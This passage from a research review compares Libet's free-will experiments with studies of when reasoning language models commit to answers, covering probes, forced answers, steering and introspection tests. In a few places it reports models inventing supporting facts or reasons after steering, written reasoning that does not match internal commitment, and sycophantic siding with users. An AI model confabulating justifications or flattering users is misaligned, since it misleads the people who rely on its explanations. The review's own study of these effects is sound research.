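Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a stricter definition in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. They ignored confidence and located the last sentence at which the forced answer changed. They tested four Qwen3 models, from 4 to 30 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-20B.

For Qwen3-4B, they report that the answer changed on only 32 per cent of questions on average, but the share varied enormously between tasks. For two of the models, the table gives the share of questions on which the forced answer was the same before the reasoning and after every sentence of it.

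| Task | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 98% | 87% |
| Writing a search query | 54% | 75% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 59% | 56% |
| Mathematics with a numerical answer | 19% | 10% |

The choice of which tool to call was almost never in doubt, which fits the early signals that Esakkiraja and colleagues read from other models before any reasoning. "Decide early" is a fair description of some tasks, but it describes mathematics poorly. When Datta and colleagues removed nearly all the reasoning, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points on the numerical questions, compared with 15 on the multiple-choice questions.

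When the answer did change, Qwen3-4B wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. This figure depends on what counts as a change, because forced answers often flip for a sentence or two and then flip back. On the numerical questions, Qwen3-4B changed its answer about seven times per run, but fewer than twice when the researchers counted only changes that lasted for several sentences. Removing brief flips makes the sequences easier to read, but it also tends to make the last change appear earlier.

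Datta and colleagues also tried harder questions. The forced answer never changed on 36 per cent of GPQA-Diamond questions and 27 per cent of the AIME problems for 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions, it never changed on 39 per cent, although only 5 per cent of the final answers were right. So a stable answer doesn't show that the model has worked out the solution. The model may have guessed at the start and kept that answer.

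### Answers that appear only near the end

For some questions, a model has no answer to commit to until it has worked through the problem. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu and colleagues gave models long strings of digits and asked whether a certain digit, such as 2, appeared an even or an odd number of times. Each occurrence reverses the answer. The models did little better than guessing when they had to answer without reasoning first.

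The researchers trained probes to predict the final answer from the activations at each token in Qwen3-32B and in a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained on all 12 of their tasks. In a digit-counting task, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B still gave the final answer a probability of 0.51 after the model had counted the second-to-last digit. After the last digit, the probability rose to 0.97. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.51 to 0.94. In another task, the model had to say whether a set of arrows connected two points, and the probes could predict the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or loop.

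On questions of common sense and general knowledge, the probes did find a signal at the very start. But early predictions from the activations were correct less often than the answers the model gave without reasoning, which were usually correct less often than its answers after reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a rough impression and not the result of a plan. Even on these tasks, the prediction became stable only towards the end of the reasoning.

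Xu's probe read one token at a time, the method that failed for Boppana and colleagues. It could combine activations in more complex ways than theirs, but it may still have missed answers spread across several tokens. This hardly matters for the digit-counting task, because a model that can only guess when asked directly probably has no early answer to find.

Decisions can also come late in tasks that don't involve arithmetic. In Mendi and Bent's experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to speak in a group conversation. A probe predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68 at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning. A classifier using only the text reached 0.63, so the activations added almost nothing. The probe's AUC was 0.976 at the end of the reasoning, but by then the model had usually written down its reasons, and Mendi and Bent warn that the probe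 may just be picking up the written explanation.

### An answer that gets lost on the way

The strongest case for late commitment comes from simple addition. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied Olmo-3-7B-Instruct after training on example answers, after further training on preferences between answers, and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked results. All three versions added four- and six-digit numbers in writing, and Dalton forced them to answer at points during the reasoning. Dalton also gave each version the partial reasoning written by the other two.

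Many of the models could give the correct sum before any reasoning. They mostly lost this ability once the reasoning began and regained it only near the end. Dalton warns against concluding that the models had forgotten the answer. A model interrupted just after writing that 7 + 5 is 12 may give a digit from the unfinished calculation, even if its activations still contain information about the full sum. The temporary drop in correct answers therefore shows how much a forced answer depends on where the reasoning is interrupted.

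Dalton counts an answer as committed from the first point after which every forced answer is correct. Across combinations of writer and reader, only 0 to 19 per cent of runs had reached this point halfway through the reasoning, and 0 to 44 per cent had reached it after four fifths. These figures come from 77 problems. The definition excludes runs that settled early on a wrong sum, and even at the end only 40 to 84 per cent of runs counted as committed, so some of the apparent lateness is due to wrong answers.

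Another of Dalton's experiments shows more directly that written reasoning can override an early answer. On ten problems, the first version had reached a wrong sum through written reasoning, although both it and the final version could give the right one without reasoning. Dalton then supplied the faulty reasoning to both. The first version gave the wrong answer on all ten problems and the final version on seven. Ten problems is a small sample, but the result resembles what Cox and colleagues found when they edited models' reasoning about anachronisms.

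The study also gives a reason to be careful with the corruption test by Scalena and colleagues. The same information often appears in two places, so a model may need it and still manage without either one. Dalton blocked the models from attending to a sentence that used a carried digit, as in "2 + 4 + 1 (carry)". This did little more damage than blocking a random sentence. Also blocking the preceding sentence, which often states the carry, changed the relevant digit in the final version's answers more often than blocking a random pair did. The double block also disturbed other digits, so the effect may not be due to the carry alone.

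### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Suppose a model writes ten sentences, and its forced answers, starting from before the first sentence, are

C, C, B, B, B, B, B, C, B, B, B.

If the model's confidence in B rises most at the third sentence, Scalena and colleagues would place the boundary there. Datta and colleagues would place the last change at the eighth sentence, or at the fourth if a change had to last three sentences to count. Dalton would also choose the eighth if B is correct, but would say that the model never committed if B is wrong. The same run can support a claim that the model committed early, late or never.

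A forced answer shows which option is in the lead, but a sentence of reasoning can shift a lot of probability between options without changing the leader. Sarfati and colleagues found that on about two thirds of questions, Eternis-Forecaster's reasoning mainly increased the probability of the answer that was already leading. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) proposes following the probabilities of all the competing answers and measuring exploration, revision and commitment separately. In one example, the answer 12 leads at first and then gradually loses probability to 18. Researchers using this method don't need to pick a single moment of decision, but the probabilities still depend on how they elicit them.

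The timing differs between tasks whichever definition is used. Models tend to settle early when they can recall the answer or recognise the right option, and late when the answer depends on a calculation too long to complete before the first word. This is also the most plausible explanation of the results on difficulty. The timing probably depends on how much of the work a particular model can do without writing, rather than on how hard people find the question. For example, adding two six-digit numbers is easy for a person on paper, but doing it in one step is hard for a small model. A large model may immediately answer a question about an obscure legal term that most people would find hard.

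The remaining dispute is whether difficulty or model family matters more. Boppana and colleagues compared easy recall with hard science. Scalena and colleagues had already removed the questions that each model could answer without reasoning, so their tasks varied less in difficulty, and differences between model families would stand out more. Some of these differences may reflect habits acquired in training, such as how long a model goes on checking an answer it has already found. A model that checks for longer will have an earlier boundary as a percentage of its text than another model, even if both need the same number of tokens to reach the answer.

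The lag between an answer appearing in the activations and in the text also varies. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* tested nine models on seven sets of questions and found that signs of an internal commitment agreed with the appearance of an answer in the text at only 62 per cent of steps on average. On multiple-choice questions, a probe midway through the reasoning may detect the option a model is about to mention instead of its final answer. Han and colleagues checked this for Qwen3-8B and found that the final answer was the stronger signal. Their probe identified the final answer 73 per cent of the time before the model had first written it, and 90 per cent afterwards.

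### Which models the findings cover

All the main studies used models whose weights anyone can download: DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models trained to imitate it, GPT-OSS, Qwen, Gemma 4 and Olmo 3. None used the strongest closed models of late 2026. Scalena and colleagues point out that outsiders can't probe the activations of such models. DeepSeek-R1 is by far the largest model in these experiments, and it dates from 2025.

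The results for smaller models suggest two opposite predictions about stronger ones. Stronger models can answer more questions without written reasoning, so on any fixed set of questions they should settle on an answer earlier. But people also give them harder problems, on which they may need written reasoning as much as a small model needs it for addition. The evidence on model size is too weak to extrapolate with confidence. Datta and colleagues found no consistent trend between 4 and 30 billion parameters.

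It is also unclear what would count as a commitment boundary in much of the work that models now do. These experiments use questions with one short answer, which researchers can request at any moment. A model that spends hours changing a large program makes many choices, and later ones can undo earlier ones. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that in such tasks the boundary may take a different form or not exist.

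## Does reading an answer from activations reveal a decision?

If a probe can predict a model's answer from its activations, the activations contain something correlated with that answer. This may be a decision, but it may also be a feature of the question or the next word the model is about to write.

### Different questions, different answers

At the last token of a prompt, a model's activations depend only on the prompt, so two runs on the same prompt have identical activations there. The runs diverge only afterwards, when the software picks tokens at random. A probe that reads these activations therefore gives both runs the same score, even if one ends in yes and the other in no. A probe that predicts answers well across many prompts may only have detected that different questions lead to different answers.

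Suppose researchers run a model many times on each of 100 prompts. Half of the prompts lead to yes in 95 per cent of runs, and the other half in 5 per cent. Anyone who can tell the two halves apart can predict yes for the first and no for the second, and will be right 95 per cent of the time, with an AUC of 0.95. No signal at the end of the prompt can do better, because nothing there distinguishes runs that give the prompt's usual answer from runs that don't.

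These figures would be the same whether the written reasoning had no effect on the answer or fully determined it. The model might already have an answer at the end of the prompt and then write text that doesn't change it. Or it might have no answer at that point and work one out step by step, usually reaching the same one because the question has only one good answer. Similarly, a pocket calculator gives the same result for 17 × 24 every time, but it doesn't have the result before it multiplies. Even if the model has no answer yet, a probe can still predict the eventual answer if some feature of the prompt correlates with it. For the anachronism questions, that feature might be a modern device in a sentence about an old war.

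In Libet's task, the instructions and the clock stay the same from one trial to the next, so a signal that predicts when people will move, or which button they will press, has to reflect something that varies within the person. Before a model starts to reason, its activations are the same every time it gets the same prompt. The usual probe test is more like predicting people's choices between charities from how they rated those charities earlier.

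### How much the prompt leaves open

Running a prompt repeatedly is the most direct way to find out how far it settles the outcome. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) collected ten responses to each prompt from four reasoning models. They looked at six behaviours, such as refusing a request or siding with a user who is in the wrong. Between 23 and 88 per cent of prompts produced more than one outcome, depending on the model and the behaviour.

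Where all ten responses agreed, Kortukov and colleagues say the model had in effect decided before it reasoned. This doesn't follow, because a model that works out its answer during the reasoning can also reach the same answer ten times. Nor do ten matching runs show that the outcome is certain, since a prompt that leads to yes in 95 per cent of runs will produce ten yeses in a row about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6).

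Where the responses differed, something after the prompt must have caused the difference. In one example, a model was 70 per cent likely to comply with a request if its reasoning began "Okay, so I need to" and 40 per cent likely if it began "Alright, so I need to". Each figure comes from only ten continuations, so chance could explain the gap. But *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) also found single tokens in GPT-3.5's output after which the model switched abruptly from low to high confidence in an answer.

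Once the reasoning has begun, two runs on the same prompt have different activations, and researchers can test whether a probe tells them apart. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, did this for probes that predict whether a model will solve a problem. An AUC compares pairs of runs, each made up of one success and one failure. If λ is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same problem, then

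AUC(overall) = λ × AUC(same problem) + (1 − λ) × AUC(different problems).

With one run per problem, λ is zero, and the overall AUC contains no information about how runs on the same problem differ. Adding more runs barely helps. With 20 runs for each prompt in the example above, 1,000 yeses and 1,000 noes would make a million yes-no pairs. Each prompt's runs would form only 19 pairs with each other, so 1,900 of the million would compare runs on the same prompt.

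Bulut used public data in which a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 had attempted each of 128 mathematics problems 256 times. After just four tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted success across problems with an AUC of 0.849. When Bulut used the same probe to distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same problem, on the 22 problems with enough of both, the AUC fell to 0.496, no better than guessing. It stayed near chance at all ten positions tested, up to 512 tokens into the reasoning.

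In a separate collection of about 192,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, Bulut used only the results of the model's other attempts at the same problem, not activations or text, to predict whether each attempt would succeed. The predictions had an AUC of 0.873.

Attempts at the same problem did differ a little. A probe that Bulut trained to separate them reached 0.556 after 32 tokens, though most of the signal came from three problems. The results show that a high AUC early in the reasoning can come almost entirely from differences between questions. They concern success in mathematics, though, so they don't measure how large this confound is for the yes-or-no answers that Cox and colleagues studied.

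### Testing the probe

Another control is to test how well a predictor does with the text alone. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gave three small models factual questions that they often could not answer. Sometimes they replied that they could not answer, and sometimes they gave a confident wrong answer. Kazei trained probes at the last token of the prompt to predict which of the two would happen, and compared them with the best of four predictors that used only features of the question, such as its words, length and the year it mentioned.

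The probe was more accurate than the best text predictor by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and by 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B, the margin was 2.2 points, which is within the noise. The Qwen3-1.7B probe's advantage fell to at most 3 points on the same questions when the target was whether an answer would be correct.

If a probe beats a text predictor, the model has already processed the prompt in some way that the text predictor can't match. The activations can't contain information missing from the prompt, since the model computes them from it. A more capable text predictor makes a stricter test, but a very capable one could work out the answer itself, so a probe might fail to beat it even if the model had settled on an answer.

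Neither Cox and colleagues nor Esakkiraja and colleagues report such a comparison alongside their main probe results. Cox's probe predicted the models' mistakes on anachronisms, but it may have detected features of the questions that misled the models.

When a probe reads activations in the middle of the reasoning, the text predictor should have access to the reasoning too. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for two Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems. Its text predictor used eleven simple features, including the number of sentences and how often the model checked its work. The predictor's AUC for whether the final answer was correct was 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one.

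The probe reached 0.81 for both. Before testing it, the researchers had decided to conclude that a probe used information in the activations only if it led by at least 0.05, and this one did not. They also tried to locate the step after which a failed solution could no longer be rescued. No single probe did this better than a rule based only on the length of the reasoning.

Probes can also detect where a question came from. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to distinguish three types of reasoning in Qwen3-14B, each represented by questions from a different collection. The probe was right every time, but its accuracy fell to 33.5 per cent, about chance, after the researchers removed everything in the activations that they could predict from the collection, the number of answer options and the length of the response.

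The fall was inevitable because each collection represented one type of reasoning, so removing all trace of the collection also removed the type. The model may therefore still treat the three types differently, but even a perfect score can't establish this when every label comes with its own format.

Another worry is that the probe itself learns the task. To measure this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compares a probe's accuracy on two tasks. The real task is to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. In the control task, each word has a randomly chosen label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so the probe can learn the labels only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang call the difference in accuracy the probe's selectivity.

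| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The more complex probe was hardly more accurate on the real task and much better at memorising, so its success is weaker evidence about the activations. The simple probe used by Cox and colleagues has little capacity to memorise. Activations from a single chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, so researchers who probe them also have to keep all the activations from one question in either the training set or the test set. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) therefore tests each probe only on questions that were not used to train it. Neither precaution removes the prompt confound, since a simple probe can still generalise to new questions by detecting what kind of question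 they are.

### The final answer or the next name?

A model often considers several candidate answers in its written reasoning. Just before it names one, its activations must contain what it needs to write that name. If that candidate happens to be the final answer, a probe that detects only the next word will seem to have detected a decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han and colleagues distinguished the next word from a decision by looking at moments when the model was about to name a wrong candidate.

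The researchers built a set of puzzles called DecisionDepth, in which every candidate appears once and in the same role, so that no surface feature marks the right one. Qwen3.5-4B wrote out its reasoning and solved 98.7 per cent of them. In 353 of the correct runs, it named a wrong candidate before it first named the right one. The researchers read the activations at the token just before the wrong name. They trained one probe to predict the name that came next and another of the same design to predict the final answer.

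The first probe recovered the next name with an accuracy of 0.966, where guessing would give 0.234. The second recovered the final answer with an accuracy of only 0.221, where guessing would give 0.186. The two guessing rates differ because the next name was always a wrong candidate. With K candidates, a probe that had merely learned to avoid the right one would have K − 1 left to guess from. Han and colleagues allow for this in what they call the emission gap:

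gap = [accuracy for next name − average of 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy for final answer − average of 1/K].

Here that is (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186), or about 0.70. It was 0.575 for Llama-3.1-8B on the same puzzles and 0.511 for Qwen3.5-4B on a public set of logic puzzles, but some of the Qwen3.5-4B positions came after the model had named the right answer.

The final-answer probe might have failed because it was too insensitive. To check, the researchers added a signal for the right answer to the activations and retrained the probe. Its accuracy was 0.975 with the signal at full strength, 0.317 at a tenth of that strength and 0.249 at a thirtieth. Any natural signal of the same form must therefore have been very weak, but the model could have stored the answer in a form the probe would miss.

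Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they tested Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions with its reasoning mode switched on. They tested every point in the reasoning where the next option the model mentioned differed from its final answer. This time the probes pooled the activations of all the tokens so far, as Boppana and colleagues did. The probes beat always guessing the most common letter by 23 percentage points on the next mention and by 63 points on the final answer, a gap of about −0.40.

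The probe seems to have followed the model's own answer. On 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, it gave the model's answer about 80 per cent of the time and the correct one about 12 per cent. It also did well before the model had mentioned any option, so it was not copying the text. But the final answer is an easier target than the next mention, because only the final answer stays the same throughout a run. The prompt confound also applies here, because the researchers tested the probe across different questions.

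Nobody knows why the pattern reversed, because the model, the task, the positions and the type of probe all changed at once. Han and colleagues tried to vary the model and the task separately, but the probes for the next mention did not train reliably on DecisionDepth. They point out that failing to train a probe is no evidence that the information is missing.

They also tried to test whether the signal controls the answer. They first checked whether their steering method could change the answer at the point where the model writes it. It changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion either way.

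In a further, exploratory test, they took the activations at one layer just before the model named one candidate and replaced them with those from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate in 70 per cent of cases, compared with about 9 per cent when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent of cases, hardly more often than when nothing was replaced. In these puzzles, the activations that settle which candidate the model names next seem to have little influence on its final answer.

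### Choosing moments by what follows them

The readiness potential appears when researchers align recordings to the moment of a movement, and in the accumulator model the ramp comes largely from this choice of moments. A probe can produce a similar curve. In DecisionDepth, the final-answer probe's accuracy rose from 0.182 at sixteen tokens before the model named the answer in its conclusion to 0.393 at four tokens before and 0.857 at one token before. This rise need not mean that a decision was gradually forming, because just before the model names a wrong candidate, its activations point to that candidate at least as clearly. Aligning the text to the final answer leaves out these moments, just as aligning recordings to a movement leaves out fluctuations that come close to the threshold without causing a movement.

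The comparison fails in one respect, because the ramp in the accumulator model exists only in the average, while the language model's information about the next name is present in individual runs and does lead to the name. Calling that information the final answer would still be a mistake. AI researchers also have a complete record of every run, so they can easily check moments chosen without regard to what followed. At random positions in the same texts, the accuracy for the next name was 0.204, close to guessing.

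This kind of selection doesn't explain the early answers that Cox and colleagues found, because the prompt ends at the same colon whatever the model writes afterwards. The prompt confound is the greater concern for their result. The words the model is about to write may still matter. When Kazei checked which tokens the refusal probe's direction made more likely, the top ten were all forms of the word "as". Nearly all the refusals began "As of my knowledge cutoff", so the probe had detected the opening of the reply.

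Apparent breakthroughs during reasoning can also depend on how researchers look for them. Bulut cut two small models' reasoning short at various points and let them continue for up to about 1,000 more tokens. With a larger allowance, one of the models could solve the same problems from almost the beginning. The first point from which it usually succeeded with the smaller allowance was therefore where the remaining work began to fit within that limit, rather than where it found the solution.

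Among 178 combinations of problem and model, Bulut found one in which the earlier text gave the model a large advantage over a fresh start. But in 127 of the others, the model solved the problem almost at once or not at all, so there was little chance of finding a breakthrough. Forced answering prevents the model from writing any further reasoning, so the commitment boundary that Scalena and colleagues measured may be the point at which a model can do the rest of the work without writing it down.

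### What would count as evidence of commitment?

A signal is stronger evidence of commitment if it predicts the answer better than the prompt alone does. Before the reasoning starts, the probe should outperform a good predictor that uses only the prompt's text, preferably on questions where the model's answer is hard to guess. Researchers could also reword each question slightly without changing its meaning. If the answers varied between versions and the probe predicted the answer to each one, the test would be closer to Libet's repeated trials. After the reasoning starts, the signal should predict how answers differ between runs on the same prompt.

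The signal should also pass the next-mention control, which means that a probe for the final answer should still find it when the model is about to name something else. The probe for Qwen3-8B passed this test, but the one for DecisionDepth did not. For a signal at the end of the prompt, the equivalent test is whether it predicts more than the opening words of the response.

Finally, changing the signal once, before the reasoning starts, should change the answer. Continued steering, as in the experiments by Cox and Esakkiraja, is a poor substitute. In *ChainSearch*, which uses arithmetic puzzles, steering before every calculation changed more outcomes than steering only before the first one, and most of the additional changes made the outcome worse.

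Kazei's experiment comes closest to the right design, although the models answered without written reasoning. Kazei changed the activations of Qwen3-1.7B only at the last token of the prompt, then let it reply undisturbed. On 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, the strongest change made every reply open like a refusal, but only 30 per cent of the replies were refusals, and the rest gave an answer. Inserting the opening word without changing the activations had about the same effect. The change to the activations seems to have worked by altering the first word, and the rest of the reply then depended on the text already written.

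A push in the opposite direction was more effective and turned 77 per cent of refusals into wrong answers, so a single early change can redirect a short reply. To test for commitment in a reasoning model, researchers would need to make such a change, score the final answer, and compare the results with those of equally strong pushes in random directions. They would also need to check whether forcing the same opening words has the same effect.

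A signal could meet all these conditions and still represent only an intention that the model can revise, as the early answers on anachronisms seem to have done. To count as a commitment in the strict sense, the answer would also have to withstand a strong argument for a different answer.

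## Is written reasoning to a model what conscious intention is to a person?

Even if a signal did mark a model's commitment to an answer, finding it would not by itself reproduce Libet's result. Libet compared brain activity with a report of awareness, whereas the model studies compare activations with written reasoning that is supposed to produce the answer.

### Matching the parts

| Libet's experiment | Nearest counterpart in a model | Where they differ |
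|---|---|---|
| Agreeing beforehand to move | The prompt | The prompt also contains the question and often the relevant facts |
| Readiness potential (RP) | Activations that predict the answer | Researchers can read the activations on every run and change them |
| Felt urge to move | Written reasoning, at first sight | The text is public, and the model takes it as input |
| W report | A statement by the model about its own state | Researchers can create the state themselves |
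| Movement | Final answer | The answer can depend on the text before it |

A model's written reasoning is more like deliberation on paper than a felt urge. It resembles doing a long multiplication, or listing the pros and cons of a job offer and then reading the list through. An urge to flex a wrist has hardly any content beyond "now", whereas written reasoning can run to thousands of words and include considerations for and against an answer.

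Some written reasoning is more like an explanation given afterwards. When researchers steered models towards an answer, the models often invented facts to support it, much as people defended a photograph they had not chosen. But the people explained their choice after making it, while the models wrote the invented facts before answering, so those facts may have helped to produce the answer. In a single text, the early sentences can also work out an answer that the later ones only restate.

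### Some inner state always comes first

A model computes every token from its activations, so there is always an earlier state that makes the token likely. This is true whether the token ends a careful proof or a thoughtless reply. Finding the answer in the activations just before the model writes it therefore doesn't show whether the written reasoning mattered.

The length of the lead is more informative, but in a model one event can come before another in two ways. It can happen in an earlier layer while the model computes a single token, or at an earlier token as the model writes. Both appear in a study of Anthropic's Claude models by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers found the direction in the activations that, on average, makes the model more likely to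 write that token now or later. They use the name "J-space" for the part of the activations that a few of these directions can describe.

Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and looked for numbers in the J-space at the last token of the prompt. The intermediate result 21 came to the top first, then 42 in later layers, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. All of this happened before the model wrote anything, so an answer can precede the text and still be the result of a step-by-step calculation.

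In another example, the lead was several words long. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The word "fight" was already in the J-space at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced it there with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight", which shows that the planned ending had also shaped the word before it.

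This kind of lead is closer to what troubles people about Libet's result, because the model writes the intervening words to reach an ending it already represents. But later text might change the outcome, as faulty reasoning often changed the predictable answers about anachronisms.

### Written text as a cause

Once the software has picked a token, the model takes it as input for everything that follows. Attention makes results computed at earlier tokens available at later ones, but a result from layer 20 can feed only into layers above 20, and it can get back to the first layer only by becoming part of the text.

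A chain of steps that never passes through a written token can't be longer than the number of layers. If each layer counts as one step, a model with 32 layers can take at most 32 dependent steps before it writes a token. Writing 100 tokens raises the limit to about 3,200. But each token, if chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000, conveys at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000), while the residual stream may hold thousands of numbers at every token.

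Gurnee and colleagues found evidence that models use this channel. They removed the strongest J-space directions from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations while it solved math word problems. This hurt its performance much more when it had to answer directly than when it wrote out its steps. The researchers attribute the difference to the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold in its activations.

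An early leaning can also influence the answer without appearing in the written reasoning, because attention gives later tokens direct access to the activations computed at the prompt. How much the answer depends on this direct route and how much on the text varies from question to question, so researchers remove or corrupt the text to find out.

A W report can't affect the movement, because the participant gives it afterwards. The wish it describes came before the movement and might have helped cause it, but Libet's experiment couldn't test this. It is easy to change a model's written reasoning, but nobody knows how to change a person's wish while leaving the rest of the brain as it was.

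### Asking a model about its own state

The closest counterpart to a W report is a model's statement about its own activations. Libet had no independent record of his volunteers' wishes, but researchers can create an internal state in a model and see whether the model reports it.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025). To get a direction for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations in response to a request to talk about bread, and subtracted its average activations for 100 other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the concept's direction to the activations from just before this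 question until the end of the reply.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before or while naming the right concept. Otherwise, it could have inferred the injection from its own output, for example by noticing that it kept writing about bread. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. The standard versions of the Claude models Lindsey tested gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

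When Lindsey injected the same concepts during unrelated questions whose answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, the model did not say yes more often. This suggests that the injection had not simply made it more inclined to say yes. The model also did not seem to be claiming an injection just so that it could mention the concept. It still reported injections on 18 per cent of trials when the prompt invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing.

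The prompt's explanation mattered, however. When asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes in 42 per cent of trials with an injection and 20 per cent of trials without one. Only two of the 50 replies with an injection suggested it had recognised what was unusual.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

In another experiment, Lindsey came closer to asking the model about an intention. The model read a sentence, such as one about a crooked painting, and had to give the first word that came to mind. Lindsey replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The model usually said it was an accident.

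Lindsey then added the "bread" direction to the activations at the original sentence, before the forced answer. Opus 4.1 called the answer an accident less often and sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind. Adding the direction afterwards, while the model read the question about its intention, had no similar effect. The model's report therefore depended on its activations before the word appeared, not just on whether "bread" suited the sentence.

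This resembles Wegner's I Spy experiment, where hearing a word shortly before a stop, but not after it, made students feel more strongly that they had intended the stop. In both experiments, someone else caused the action, and a well-timed thought led the subject to take more credit for it. The model's report draws on a real earlier state, but it can still be wrong about what caused the word.

### What the reports depend on

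Later studies have examined the injection experiment in models whose weights are public. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that some components respond to the injection and suppress others that push the model towards its default answer of "no". Before the training that turns it into an assistant, Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injection roughly 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. After that training, it gave no false alarms with several versions of the prompt but did with some others.

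Macar and colleagues also removed the direction in the activations that makes the finished model refuse requests. The detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and the false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. A model that says "no" may therefore have the relevant information but have been trained not to claim inner states. W reports have a similar weakness, since people may need stronger evidence of an urge before they mention it unprompted than before they confirm it when asked.

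Detecting an injection and identifying it seem to be different abilities. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models could often detect an injection without being able to identify it. The models tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

Even a wrong guess may come from the model's internal state. Gurnee and colleagues wrote the start of a reply in which Claude said it had detected an injected thought, then let Claude complete the sentence. When nothing had been injected, Claude's most likely word was "elephant", which was already prominent in the J-space while the model read the question.

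Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether detection amounts to self-monitoring. In Lindsey's experiment, every injection also made the model's state unusual, so a model could succeed by detecting anything unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often mistook these for injections, even when told to distinguish the two. The researchers could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) offers a more favourable interpretation. It identified components that influence whether a model reports an injection and where the model locates it.

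An injection is also artificial, whereas a W report concerns an urge that arose by itself. *Latent Introspection* (2026) comes a little closer to Libet's procedure, because the models had to detect injections made earlier in the text. The results depended heavily on the prompt. A document about introspection cut the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 75 to 38 per cent, but helped a Qwen model.

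A model may be no better than an outside observer at reporting its own naturally occurring states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which models reported their temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. A model that had been told to write a "crazy" sentence usually reported a high temperature, whatever the setting was. Another model that read the same text could estimate the temperature just as well. Nisbett and Wilson had argued that people, too, often explain their own behaviour as an observer would.

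Some evidence points the other way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that was trained to predict its own behaviour and did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, but it calls the evidence for special access to inner states mixed. To compare a model's report of a decision with W, researchers would have to know whether the report draws on the process that produced the decision. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes testing this by looking for computations that the decision and the report share.

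### Access without experience

Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, where information is available for reasoning and report, from phenomenal consciousness, where there is something it feels like to be in a state. Lindsey thinks the injection results could arguably be evidence of a form of access consciousness, but says they do not bear directly on phenomenal consciousness. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number exceeded a threshold. The alteration would cause these reports and they would be accurate, but nobody would think the rule felt anything.

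Vivid descriptions don't settle the matter either. When Claude Opus 4.1 called an injected thought "overly intense", the experiment could confirm that the model had detected the thought and identified the concept, but not that the thought was intense. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing J-space directions made Claude's accounts of its own experience flat and mechanical, and did the same to its descriptions of a person opening a letter from a long-lost friend. Claude's language about experience therefore seems to depend on a general ability to describe experiences, whether they are attributed to Claude or to someone else.

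Their paper compares the J-space with the global workspace. In global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to many specialised processes. Stanislas Dehaene, a co-author of the 2012 accumulator model, and Lionel Naccache responded in a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026). They see several close similarities to the human workspace, but also discuss their limits and propose further tests.

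Few doubt that the people in Libet's experiment felt an urge to move. The dispute is about when they felt it and whether it had any effect. With a model, even if its report were accurate and perfectly timed, we still wouldn't know whether it had felt anything.

### A hidden decision or unwritten deliberation?

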